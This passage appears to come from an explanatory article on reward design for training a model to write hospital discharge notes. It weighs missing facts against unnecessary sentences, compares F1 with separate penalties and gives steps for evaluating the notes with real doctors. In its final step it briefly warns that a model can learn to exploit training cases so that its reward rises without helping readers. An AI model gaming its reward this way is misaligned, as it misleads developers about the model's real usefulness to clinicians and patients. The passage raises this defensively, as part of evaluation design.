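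The order of B and C depends on how much worse it is to miss the blood culture than the date of an X-ray. If bacteria grow in the culture, the woman may need a different antibiotic, and she may not get it in time if nobody looks up the result. Someone has to judge how much worse that is before a formula can apply the judgment consistently.

Someone still has to judge what is relevant when a reader replaces the list. The culture counts once if one of ten questions is about it, and as much as in the right half of the table if five of fourteen are. A reward for predicting readmission weights the culture by how much it helps the prediction, but a developer chose readmission as the outcome. Edits and preferences reflect the judgments of the experts who supplied them.

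Counting votes or matching reference summaries can give too little weight to an important fact that is easy to forget. If most hospital doctors leave pending results out of their discharge notes, a model trained on those notes will learn to treat pending results as unimportant, even though a family doctor who isn't told about one may miss it.

### The price of an omission and of an addition

Once the facts have weights, a developer still has to decide how bad an unnecessary sentence is compared with a missing fact. One simple way is to charge for each separately:

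cost = total weight of the missing facts + p × number of unnecessary sentences

An ordinary fact has a weight of 1, and p is the price of an unnecessary sentence. The draft with the lowest cost wins:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 30p | 2 + 3p | 5 |
| Culture × 5 | 30p | 6 + 3p | 5 |

If all facts count equally, A is best only if p is below 0.074, which means that missing one fact is worse than reading 13.5 useless sentences. C is best only if p is above 1, and B is best in between. If the culture counts five times as much as any other fact, B is never best. A is then best if missing an ordinary fact is worse than reading six useless sentences, and otherwise C is best.

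These figures let a doctor make the choice by saying how many useless sentences they would read to avoid missing one ordinary fact. The β in an F-beta score expresses a similar trade-off, but few clinicians could say which β they would choose.

F1 also penalizes the same useless sentence by different amounts in different notes. Deleting one raises B's score by 0.035 but A's by only 0.008, so the incentive to cut is weakest when the note is longest. A separate penalty would be the same for both notes.

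A constant penalty per sentence is still a simplification, because useless sentences do more harm in a note the reader can't finish. A doctor with time for 15 sentences can read all of B, so its three useless sentences do little harm. The same doctor can't finish A, and deleting ten of its useless sentences would raise the average number of facts the doctor learns from 3.75 to 5. A penalty that rises once a note is too long for the reader to finish would fit this doctor better, although it would give a model less reason to cut a short note.

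Video descriptions provide some evidence for rewarding both precision and recall. On one benchmark, Gao and colleagues raised precision from 42.0% to 43.1% by rewarding precision alone, and to 48.2% by rewarding both. Recall was 36.3% with the combined reward and highest, at 39.9%, when they rewarded recall alone. Adding recall to the reward therefore did not lower precision, but whether this holds for clinical notes is unknown.

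### An order of steps

A developer who wants to train a model to write discharge notes could proceed in this order:

1. **Name the reader and the decision.** Here, a family doctor has a week-old note and must decide whether to change the treatment. A billing clerk or a surgeon would need a different list, and probably a different document.
2. **Weight the facts.** Several family doctors should do this independently, before they see any drafts. If one of them considers a fact dangerous to miss and the others do not, they should discuss the case that worries that doctor before anyone averages the weights.
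3. **Price omissions and additions separately.** The same doctors can say how many useless sentences they would accept to avoid missing an ordinary fact. False statements need their own, higher price. Reporting each total separately makes it easier to see whether a model improved by finding more facts or by writing less.
4. **Test the notes on real readers.** Doctors should get notes from the trained and untrained models at random, with only as much time as they would have in a clinic, and then say what they would do next. The patients and questions should be new, because a model can learn to exploit the ones used in training. If the doctors don't look up the blood culture, the developer should revise the weights or prices, even if the model's reward went up.
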